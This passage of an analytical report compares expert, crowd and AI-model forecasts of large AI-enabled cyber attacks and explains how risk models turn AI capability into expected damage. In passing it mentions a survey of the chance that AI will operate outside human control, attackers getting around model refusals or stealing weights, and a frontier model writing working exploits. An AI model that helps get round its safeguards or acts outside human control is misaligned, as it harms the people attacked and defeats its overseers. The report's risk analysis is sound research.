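The threshold of 50 deaths is also much easier to reach than the threshold of $100 billion. No event on Johansmeyer's list cost $100 billion, but a single bad train crash can kill 50 people. A ransomware attack on a group of hospitals could kill that many while costing a few hundred million dollars. The 62% therefore probably reflects the chance of 50 deaths more than the chance of a $100 billion loss.

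LEAP's experts probably know more about AI than about computer security. The experts in its *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the same $100 billion threshold but a much higher one for deaths. They ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous ratings and reasons. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democracy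 or privacy.

On average, the experts gave a 21% probability of catastrophic harm from the category "weapons and cyberattacks" by late 2030 (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards. With "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards, the average falls to 12%, so the experts seem to think such safeguards could remove over 40% of the risk. However, each expert had to imagine what those safeguards would be, because the researchers deliberately kept the description short.

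The category combines malware with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so the answers about malware can't be separated from the rest. One expert may have been thinking of an engineered pandemic and another of a collapsed payment system. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, fewer than the headline number of 272.

The scale also has a gap between "severe" financial loss, which ends at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" loss, which starts at $100 billion, so a $50 billion attack fits neither. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cause more damage than that every year. This suggests that the scale counts harm that builds up over time as well as single events.

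The Forecasting Research Institute also collects forecasts from AI models. Its dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), shows the median forecast of four models. These are the highest-scoring eligible models on an index of AI ability, with no more than one from each model family. When the dashboard opened in September 2026, it used Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits a probability with a short explanation.

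AIRO's headline forecast is for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. On 10 September the median was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). LEAP's human experts had given 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 on a similar question. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). These numbers have little bearing on cyber attacks, because it is hard to see how a cyber attack could kill 800 million people.

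AIRO tracks cyber risk separately, at lower levels of harm, and updates those probabilities every week. It forecasts the total harm from AI-related cyber incidents, measuring deaths, illness and economic damage on a common scale where $220 billion in damage equals 100,000 deaths. Because AIRO adds incidents together, a high cyber probability on its dashboard would not necessarily mean that any single large attack is likely. If AI played a part in all cybercrime, ordinary crime would cause more than $220 billion in damage in less than six months, based on the yearly cost estimated by Lukosiute and colleagues.

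### Attacks of no stated size

The NCSC states its forecasts in words. In June 2026 its head, Richard Horne, said the agency's latest assessment found it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI against known vulnerabilities in old technology in Britain's critical infrastructure. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes the judgement, and the cybersecurity news site The Record also reported it.

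British intelligence analysts give such phrases fixed meanings, on a scale called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) probability yardstick. "Highly likely" means about 80% to 90%, and "likely" means about 55% to 75%.

The probability is high because the event only requires attackers to use AI against an old system with a known flaw. A failed attempt to use an AI tool on one water company's unpatched pump controller would arguably count. Some of the AI-enabled campaigns that the FBI warned of in December 2026 may already count. An earlier NCSC assessment, which looked ahead to 2027, also forecast what attackers would be able to do rather than how much damage they would cause. It judged that AI tools would "highly likely" give more states and other groups the ability to break into systems.

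Headlines can easily omit these details. When the agency repeated its warning in November, the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* included the phrase "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", referring to Britain. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) called such attacks "likely", a noticeably lower probability on the official scale. Constantin's article has one headline about malware and another about ransomware. A reader of any of these could reasonably think the NCSC had forecast successful, damaging attacks with a probability of 80% or more.

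Bridgewater's forecast comes closest to covering a very large attack, but it is vague. On 13 November 2026, Attar and Habib wrote that the firm invests on the basis of a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing" attack within a year. They put no dollar figure on "destabilizing" and left the likely economic effects to a later paper. NotPetya cost about $10 billion without destabilising the world economy, so they presumably mean something larger. They could also mean an attack on something like the payment system, where lost confidence might do more harm than the direct damage.

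Some of their reasons are not based on the incident counts. An attacker needs only one serious flaw that defenders haven't fixed. Developers are using AI to write new code faster than anyone can secure it. Attackers have only begun to learn how to use the models, so they probably have more room to improve than defenders do. These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but not to choose 33% over 10% or 50%.

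Investors may also act on a higher probability than the one they believe. An investor who thinks there is a 15% chance of a crash might sensibly act as if the chance were 30%, if being caught unprepared would cost far more than unnecessary insurance. Bridgewater's number could be an estimate, a cautious planning figure, or a bit of both.

Users of the public forecasting site Metaculus forecast a narrower event. In late 2025, they gave an 11% chance that a cyber attack targeting AI systems would cause a significant power blackout in the United States before 2028. This forecast is about a year old, and it leaves out blackouts from attacks on the grid's own computers.

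### Warnings without a probability of attack

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, collected answers from 111 people who work on national security (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. The most common worry was misuse of AI by adversaries, which 72% placed among the top three threats to national security. Respondents were optimistic about AI's value for defence against cyber attacks but expected attackers to benefit first.

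The survey's median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Bridgewater's one-in-three figure is unrelated, since it covers a different event over one year. The middle half of the survey's answers ran from 15% to 75%, so respondents disagreed widely.

*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, November 2026) describes conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity. All of them expected constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive attacks on business and critical infrastructure over the next 18 months (until about May 2028). The best case they described was regular outages and small scares, such as losing access to a bank or air travel for a day. Most of the top AI and government leaders expected at least small attacks and feared much larger ones.

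VandeHei and Allen say they write "neither to forecast nor frighten", and their column gives no probability or damage threshold. The agreement is still some evidence, since the group included both enthusiasts for fast AI development and people who want to stop it. But the journalists chose whom to talk to, and the conversations were private. Some of the people they spoke to also have a commercial interest in the subject. For example, Horacio Rozanski, who called the present the "fog before the war", runs Booz Allen, a cyber defence contractor.

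The column also cites Bridgewater's one in three, so it should not count as separate support for that number. It predicts that many disruptions will come from mistakes organisations make as they hurry to upgrade their systems, rather than from attacks.

### Ordinary cybercrime under slow and rapid AI

LEAP also forecast everyday cybercrime, measured by the losses victims report to the FBI. The panel considered two scenarios for AI by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

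With slow progress, the median expert expects reported losses to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, the three forecasts are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. The 2031 forecast is $24 billion, or about 52%, higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Many respondents expect most of the growth to come from deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages.

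These forecasts look cautious. They imply that losses will grow by about 14% a year with slow AI and 22% with rapid AI. From 2022 to 2025, losses grew by about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. The median expert therefore expects growth to slow even if AI overtakes the best humans. In the rapid scenario, the experts give only a one-in-four chance that losses will reach $93 billion or more in 2031, and reaching $93 billion would take growth at about the recent pace. Growth may well slow as the total gets larger, but the panel's slow scenario already looks out of date for hacking, because models can take over a well-protected test network by themselves.

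Neither scenario is very informative about major attacks, because the FBI's count consists mostly of fraud and an attack like the one on Jaguar Land Rover would barely change it.

### The forecasts side by side

| Source | Who and when | Event | Horizon | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | AI experts, superforecasters and the public, May–June 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |
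| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | AI experts, May–June 2026 | Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI | 2031 | $46 billion with slow AI progress, $70 billion with rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute (AIRO) | Four AI models, September 2026 | AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 12 months; 2030; 2050 | 0.01%; 0.47%; 6% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk experts (272 in the study), September–November 2025 | Catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons or cyber attacks: over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion, or equivalent | Late 2030 | 21%, or 12% with added safeguards |
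| ITPro, quoting the NCSC | British government analysts, June 2026 | Attackers use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology | 2028 | "Highly likely" (about 80–90%) |
| Attar and Habib | Bridgewater, November 2026 | "Economically destabilizing" attack, no dollar figure | One year | One in three |
| Metaculus | Users of the site, late 2025 | Significant US blackout from a cyber attack targeting AI systems | Before 2028 | 11% |
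| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 national security practitioners, April–July 2026 | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% |
| VandeHei and Allen | More than 50 leaders, November 2026 | Constant, highly disruptive attacks | 18 months | No probability |

### From 2050 back to a single year

To compare LEAP's forecast with Bridgewater's, we need the same period for both. LEAP's experts gave the event a 62% chance by 2050, and a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 if it comes at all:

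62% × 25% ≈ 15% by 2031

That is about five years from the date of the survey. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly probability is:

1 − (1 − 0.155)^(1/5) ≈ 3.3%

"By 2031" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, so a range of 3% to 4% a year is more accurate. The superforecasters' answers give a similar result of 17.5% by 2031, or just under 4% a year.

Bridgewater's 33% is about ten times as high. LEAP's experts gave even odds that the event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies a 31% chance by that year. Bridgewater gives roughly the same probability for a single year as LEAP's experts give for about nine years.

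The risk probably changes over time. The same answers imply a rate of about 5% a year between 2031 and 2035 and about 4% a year after that, so the experts seem to expect the risk to be highest in the early 2030s. This doesn't help explain Bridgewater's figure, which is for the coming year.

Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the medians for two questions may come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give the event a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of happening by 2050, and a 10%, 25% and 60% chance of happening early if it does happen. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But the forecasters' own chances of an early event are 9%, 15% and 12%, so the true median is 12%. With LEAP's full set of answers, the product could be too high or too low, but it is unlikely to be off by anywhere near a factor of ten.

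The Delphi study's 21% over five years converts to about 4.6% a year, or about 2.5% with the added safeguards. This is close to LEAP's rate, even though the Delphi question required a million deaths and LEAP's required only 50. The Delphi panel was more pessimistic than the similar rates suggest, perhaps because its members rated only risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. On LEAP's question, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, so specialists' pessimism doesn't explain that result.

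### Why is Bridgewater's figure ten times higher?

The definitions differ in ways that partly cancel out. LEAP's event includes accidents and military systems, which should make it more likely than a cyber attack alone. If cyber attacks accounted for a third of LEAP's risk (a made-up share), the yearly probability of a qualifying cyber attack would be about 1%, and the gap would grow to thirtyfold. But Bridgewater may mean an attack that costs much less than $100 billion.

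Two other Metaculus forecasts, about AI malfunctions before 2032, suggest how much a lower damage threshold could matter. Users gave an 80% chance of a malfunction that kills at least 100 people or costs at least $1 billion, and a 40% chance of one that kills at least 1,000 or costs at least $200 billion, or roughly 23% and 8% a year. Raising the damage threshold 200-fold and the death threshold tenfold therefore cut the yearly rate to about a third. If the same holds for attacks, a lower threshold might explain a threefold difference at most, since a $1 billion attack would hardly destabilise an economy.

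Other conditions can matter just as much. The RAND Forecasting Initiative ran a question about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure that excluded criminals without ties to a state, countries outside the G20 and most disruptions shorter than two hours. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the event did not happen.

The forecasts were also made five months apart. LEAP's panel finished on 10 June, before Artex came out and before the autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks. Some members mentioned Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, so the panel did know about that model. If the panel had answered in November, its numbers would probably have been higher.

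They would have needed very strong evidence to reach 33%, though. A probability of 3.3% means odds of about 1 to 29, and 33% means odds of about 1 to 2, so the autumn's events would have to be about 15 times as likely if a destabilising attack were coming within a year as if it were not. A wave of mostly smaller attacks is some evidence of more danger, but we would also expect one if attackers were only using AI to do more of what they already did. A twofold or threefold increase in the probability seems easier to justify than a tenfold one.

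The rest of the gap probably comes from who gave the numbers and why. LEAP's experts and the public answered the same question in the same weeks, and the experts' 62% by 2050 implies more than twice the yearly risk of the public's 35%. Bridgewater is a single firm, while LEAP's figure is the middle of many answers, some of which may have been as high as Bridgewater's. Bridgewater also made its estimate to help manage money, so it has reason to prefer overestimating the risk to underestimating it.

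A factor of two or three from each of these sources would account for the whole gap. That split is a rough guess, and asking Bridgewater's analysts and LEAP's panel to forecast the same precisely defined event on the same day would test it. Until then, a few per cent is easier to defend than one in three as the chance of a $100 billion cyber attack in the coming year. The chance of a $10 billion attack, which has at least one precedent in NotPetya, should be considerably higher.

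## How is a damage forecast built from what AI can do?

Researchers start with something AI can do, then estimate who would use that ability, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would cause in dollars. GovAI's study of computer worms suggests that a $10 billion worm attack would become about three times as likely if AI let many ordinary hackers write the most powerful kind of exploit. SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, modelled nine other kinds of attack and estimated that the AI of late 2025 already raised the expected damage from seven of them. The finding that AI raises the risk is easier to trust than the size of the increase, which depends on a few dozen people's estimates of things that nobody has measured.

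### The worms of 2017

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines how much more damage worms would do if AI made them easier to build. It covers only worms that wipe, lock or corrupt data on a large number of machines. The last two major ones, WannaCry and NotPetya, both used an exploit called EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many computer owners had not installed it.

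WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It searched the local network and the internet for vulnerable Windows machines, copied itself to each one without anyone clicking on anything, locked the files and demanded a ransom. North Korea apparently released it to raise money, but the ransom accounts received only about $250,000. WannaCry stopped locking files if it found that a certain nonsense web address existed. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address, which prevented most of the further damage. By then the worm had infected about 230,000 machines.

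NotPetya followed on 27 June. It reached its first victims through a supply-chain attack in which Russian state hackers tampered with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. The worm spread only within networks, but it could reach even patched machines by using passwords taken from an infected machine's memory. The ransom demand was a disguise, since paying could not restore the files. About three quarters of the roughly 670,000 infections were in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk was infected through a single computer in its Ukrainian operation and nearly lost all its data. One crucial backup server, in Ghana, survived because of a power cut shortly before the attack.

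Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost $3 billion to $10 billion, and they put more weight on the upper figure. It comes from a study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and $7.3 billion in lost revenue among the companies that depended on them. The sum may be too high because rival firms probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low because it leaves out every Ukrainian company. The lower figure scales up a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP.

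The evidence on WannaCry is weaker. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion, which is probably too high because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from English hospitals' losses gives about $1 billion.

### Why the exploit matters most

EternalBlue is an example of what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit. Such an exploit infects a machine without any action by its user, lets the attacker run programs on it remotely with at least an administrator's powers, and works on more than 10 million machines. They argue that writing one is the main obstacle to building a worm like WannaCry.

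NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, while ransomware comparable to what the two worms carried sells for about $1,000, and the other software they used was free. Brokers who buy exploits for governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, a price that would collapse if thousands of individual hackers could write them. The timing is also consistent with the exploit being the hard part to get, since both worms appeared within eleven weeks of its leak and there has been no other worm attack on this scale since 2009.

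However, the leak gave everyone EternalBlue, and the damaging worms were still built by two states. Many individual hackers presumably wanted to do the same, but none managed it in the weeks before most owners installed the patch. Even the North Korean team made several mistakes in WannaCry's code. The rest of the work of building a worm must therefore be fairly hard too. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this but expect an AI model good enough to write elite exploits to be good at writing worms as well.

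An attacker might be able to build a very damaging worm without an elite exploit. The worm could combine several weaker exploits, or use AI to rewrite its own code as it spreads and so get past defences. The GovAI study leaves out both possibilities, so it covers only one way AI could lead to such a worm.

### From ability to expected damage

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group they estimate its capability (the chance that its members could build such a worm within a year) and its willingness (the chance that at least one member would release a worm if able to). Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that group. They then combine the groups:

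chance of an attack = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)

expected damage = chance of an attack × damage if it happens

Each (1 − p) is the chance that a group does not attack, so multiplying them gives the chance that nobody does. Adding the five values of p would double-count the years in which two groups attack. The extra damage due to AI is the expected damage with the new ability minus the expected damage without it.

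This example uses invented numbers and only two groups. Individual hackers have a 1% chance of being capable and a 90% chance of being willing, so their p is 0.9%. A state has a 90% chance of being capable and a 5% chance of being willing, so its p is 4.5%. An attack would cause $20 billion in damage.

Without better AI: 1 − (0.991 × 0.955) ≈ 5.4%, and 5.4% × $20 billion ≈ $1.1 billion a year

Now suppose AI raises the individual hackers' capability to 10%, which makes their p 9%.

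With better AI: 1 − (0.91 × 0.955) ≈ 13.1%, and 13.1% × $20 billion ≈ $2.6 billion a year

AI therefore adds about $1.5 billion a year in damage. An ability that spreads to individuals matters much more than one that makes states slightly better at attacking, because most individuals who are willing to attack lack the ability, while nearly all capable states choose not to.

Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates, before any further improvement in AI, follow the same pattern:

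| Group | Estimated number | Can write an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one would attack if able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
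| The most capable states | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

Putting these medians into the formula gives a chance of about 4% a year, almost all of it from states. The historical rate is higher, at about 13% a year, based on two such attacks since 2009. The forecast is lower partly because Halstead and Righetti judge states' willingness to attack over a longer period, which includes many years without an attack.

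A rough calculation with the same medians shows how much the professional hackers' overall chance of success depends on work other than writing the exploit. If AI raises their chance of writing an elite exploit to 25% but helps with nothing else, their overall chance rises only from about 4% to 6%, because few of them could finish the worm. If AI also removes every other difficulty, their overall chance is about 25%.

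Even that could be too low. The formula treats everyone in a group as equally capable, so if a quarter of them can do it, the formula uses a 25% chance that they all can. If five willing hackers each had an independent 25% chance of being able to do it, the probability that at least one could would be 76%. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

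The damage figure is also uncertain. WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, and simple extrapolation implies that another 12 hours would have brought 248 million infections and $2.2 trillion in damage. Halstead and Righetti consider this far too high because defenders would have disconnected machines, the worm would have run short of new ones to infect, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. They rely more on worm scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, in which damage ranges from $85 billion to $193 billion, and settle on about $150 billion as a rough upper bound.

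The lower bound is $10 billion in the chapter on damage but $1 billion in the final calculation. That difference moves the middle of the range, on a logarithmic scale, from about $39 billion to $12 billion, so the choice of lower bound could change the result threefold.

Halstead and Righetti combine all the inputs and estimate that widespread ability to write elite exploits would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The upper end of each 90% interval is 10 to 100 times the lower end.

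### What the survey respondents expected

GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute also ran a pilot survey on the question, which 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts answered in July and August 2025. In a second wave in December and January, the 13 superforecasters answered again, but only 4 experts did. All of them had received a 16-page summary of the research that left out the research's own estimates.

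Respondents had to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier models enabled 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to write elite exploits after three months of full-time work. They were to assume that the models were open-weight and had no safeguards. The first wave gave these medians for 2026:

| Forecast for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion, without better AI | About 12% | About 5% |
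| The same, with the imagined ability | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without better AI | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the imagined ability | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The first row follows from the reported increases, which were 3.5-fold for the experts and threefold for the superforecasters. NotPetya is the only worm since 2009 that may have cost $10 billion. One such worm in 17 years is a rate of about 6% a year, so the superforecasters' 5% is close to the historical rate and the experts' 12% is about twice as high.

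The starting figures for expected damage are much harder to believe. The historical average is around $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti themselves call the survey's figures implausible. If the superforecasters see a 5% chance of an attack costing at least $10 billion but expect $10 billion in damage on average, such an attack would have to cost close to $200 billion on average, which is more than Halstead and Righetti's upper bound.

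Tiny probabilities of enormous losses probably explain much of this. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the average. Few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, but which one they choose can determine the average.

Halstead and Righetti prefer to combine the survey's probabilities with their own damage range. Without better AI, this gives damage of $2.4 billion a year using the experts' probabilities (90% interval $470 million to $12 billion) and $990 million using the superforecasters' ($110 million to $7.8 billion).

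The largest disagreement was over who would be willing to attack. For criminal gangs and other teams of about ten, the authors put the chance at 4%, the median expert at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. For states such as North Korea, the figures were 4%, 57% and 18%. The authors point out that no known criminal gang has released a worm meant to cause destruction on a national or global scale. Such a gang would risk a police response and the loss of its home government's protection. Terrorist groups of the same size might not care about these risks, but they have never launched a major worm.

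Respondents also disagreed about what the imagined ability would change. The median expert in the second wave thought individual professionals had roughly no chance of completing the rest of a worm within a year, even with an elite exploit. If that is right, and AI helps only with exploits, those hackers would add almost nothing to the risk. The experts who forecast that the risk would more than triple presumably expected AI to help with the other steps too, or to strengthen gangs and states. One wave had four experts and the other had eight, so one or two people could also account for the difference.

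### Safeguards, a head start for defenders, and dates

The first-wave respondents compared unrestricted open-weight release with two other policies. Under one, companies keep the model closed, train it to refuse requests for exploits and protect its weights well enough to stop a moderate effort by an individual hacker. Under the other, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security researchers get the unrestricted model four months before its open-weight release.

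The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm. Respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected little effect. Respondents thought safeguards would mostly stop less skilled attackers, because more capable groups could get around the refusals, or steal the weights and sell exploits to others.

Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough for defenders, who might have many flaws to fix. Patches also take time to install. Halstead and Righetti think a patch takes two weeks to three months after its release to reach 90% of machines running widely used software. A flaw fixed in the first month could therefore be mostly gone by the model's public release, but one fixed in the fourth month might not be. Other respondents objected that the eventual open-weight release would cancel much of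 the benefit, since attackers could keep using the model to find new flaws.

The median expert expected AI to provide the imagined ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029, according to the study's summary, though its main text gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these dates conservative because the survey came before Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws. It also built an exploit that took full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system without any action by a user, which meets every condition for an elite exploit except the number of machines.

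Those results came from Anthropic's own experts with very large computing budgets, so they don't show that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could do the same. At the time of writing, Halstead and Righetti did not think the threshold had been met, since nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would meet it. Given the delay AISI measured, such a model may already exist. Only a trial with human hackers could settle whether the threshold has been met.

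### Nine attacks, broken into steps

A worm is a single event, while most cybercrime consists of many separate attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present SaferAI's risk models for nine kinds of attack. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. Each risk model has the same basic form:

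expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers break an attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. It lists 14 aims, such as getting into a network, gaining wider privileges and moving to other machines. The attacker has to succeed at every step included in the risk model, so the researchers multiply the probabilities of success at each step.

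Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year, and each successful attack costs the victim $500,000. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 60%, so each attempt has a 12% chance of success and the expected damage is $60 million a year. If AI raises each step's success rate by a quarter, to 62.5%, 50% and 75%, the overall chance rises to about 23% and the expected damage nearly doubles, to about $117 million a year.

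The researchers then link these numbers to AI scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards. For each step, experts estimate how likely the attacker is to succeed with help from an AI model that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They make similar estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

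Building such a forecast takes a lot of work. A single scenario, ransomware against a small company, needed 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human experts with copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the copies' answers for implausible values.

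A Bayesian network combines the estimates. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities, each with a range of probabilities, and its arrows show which quantities depend on which. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the individual steps and quantities, and from those to the total damage. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals that reflects the experts' uncertainty as well as their best guesses.

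The researchers compared attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best AI of late 2025, and attackers with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The late-2025 AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and the stronger AI raised it further. In some scenarios, the increase came mostly from more attackers, while in others it came mostly from a higher chance of success or more damage per successful attack. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

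In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable states, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline ranges, with less room for very large values. This lowers the average, so at least part of the reduction comes from how the estimates were made.

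Only one scenario had answers from human experts to check the simulated experts against. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. They also predicted a much smaller increase in total risk, in some comparisons less than a tenth as large. If the human experts are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. However, the human experts weren't entirely consistent. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the value without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

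Phishing showed the largest increase with late-2025 AI, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. That result therefore depends far more on the simulated experts' prior assumptions about AI-written e-mails than on the benchmark scores. The risk models also assume that defences stay the same as AI improves, and SaferAI has not yet tested them against real incidents. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

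The results for late-2025 AI are also out of date. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, whereas newer models can take over whole test networks. The scenario in which AI solves every task is probably a better guide to the present. Once AI does solve every task, the risk models would need harder benchmarks to measure further progress.

### Is it better to ask experts directly?

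In a public exchange with SaferAI's researchers, a critic of their method argued that multiplying many small estimates is less informative than asking experts for the total. An expert who has studied a new AI model in detail knows much more about it than its benchmark scores show. If experts agree on each step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a fixed formula hides that disagreement.

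The critic also pointed to feedback effects that the multiplication leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, attackers will run out of easy targets, and governments may step in. For example, if AI doubles the success rate of ransomware attacks, the damage doubles under SaferAI's formula. If the profits also attract 50% more attackers, the damage triples. But if victims then improve their defences enough to halve the success rate, the damage falls to only 50% above its original level.

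SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. When asked for a total, two experts may have different attacks in mind, so it is hard to tell whether they really disagree. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, though the researchers accept that this may not apply to AI and cyber attacks. They also want to know where the risk comes from, which a single figure for total damage would not show. In the ransomware scenario that human experts rated, gaining wider privileges was a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, but moving between machines was the bigger obstacle for attackers with late-2025 AI.

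They agreed that the missing feedback is a weakness. They could add links between profit and the number of attacks, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link from very little data. They also doubted that experts account for such feedback any better when they estimate a total.

The GovAI study used both methods, and its results support both sides to some extent. Direct questions and the risk model both indicated that elite exploits would raise the risk several times over. But the direct estimates of total damage were about ten times the historical average, and the authors could see that the risk model depended on how willing states and gangs were to attack, which they could then examine separately. Halstead and Righetti also avoid much of the feedback problem by forecasting only the first major worm, since that attack could lead to better defences or to imitators, which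 would change the risk of later attacks. SaferAI can't do the same for ransomware, where thousands of attacks a year give attackers and defenders time to adapt.

SaferAI's researchers hope to collect both kinds of estimate in future and use the direct ones to find out where their steps are unrealistic. So far they have lacked the time, and the money to pay the experts.

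## How far can these forecasts be trusted?

Forecasts of very large cyber attacks have almost no track record. The few forecasting questions that have resolved were about unlikely events that did not happen, which is consistent with nearly any low probability. Related predictions have a longer record, and they have been wrong in opposite directions. Officials have warned for decades of catastrophic cyber attacks that did not happen, while AI has progressed faster than forecasters expected.

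### Two questions that have come due

Between 19 December 2025 and 1 July 2026, 67 people made 327 forecasts on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no such attack on a G20 country's critical infrastructure happened. But hardly any time remained before the question closed, so the final forecast doesn't show what the crowd expected for the whole half-year.

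The Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyber attack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave this about a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

Both crowds look good by the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

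Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

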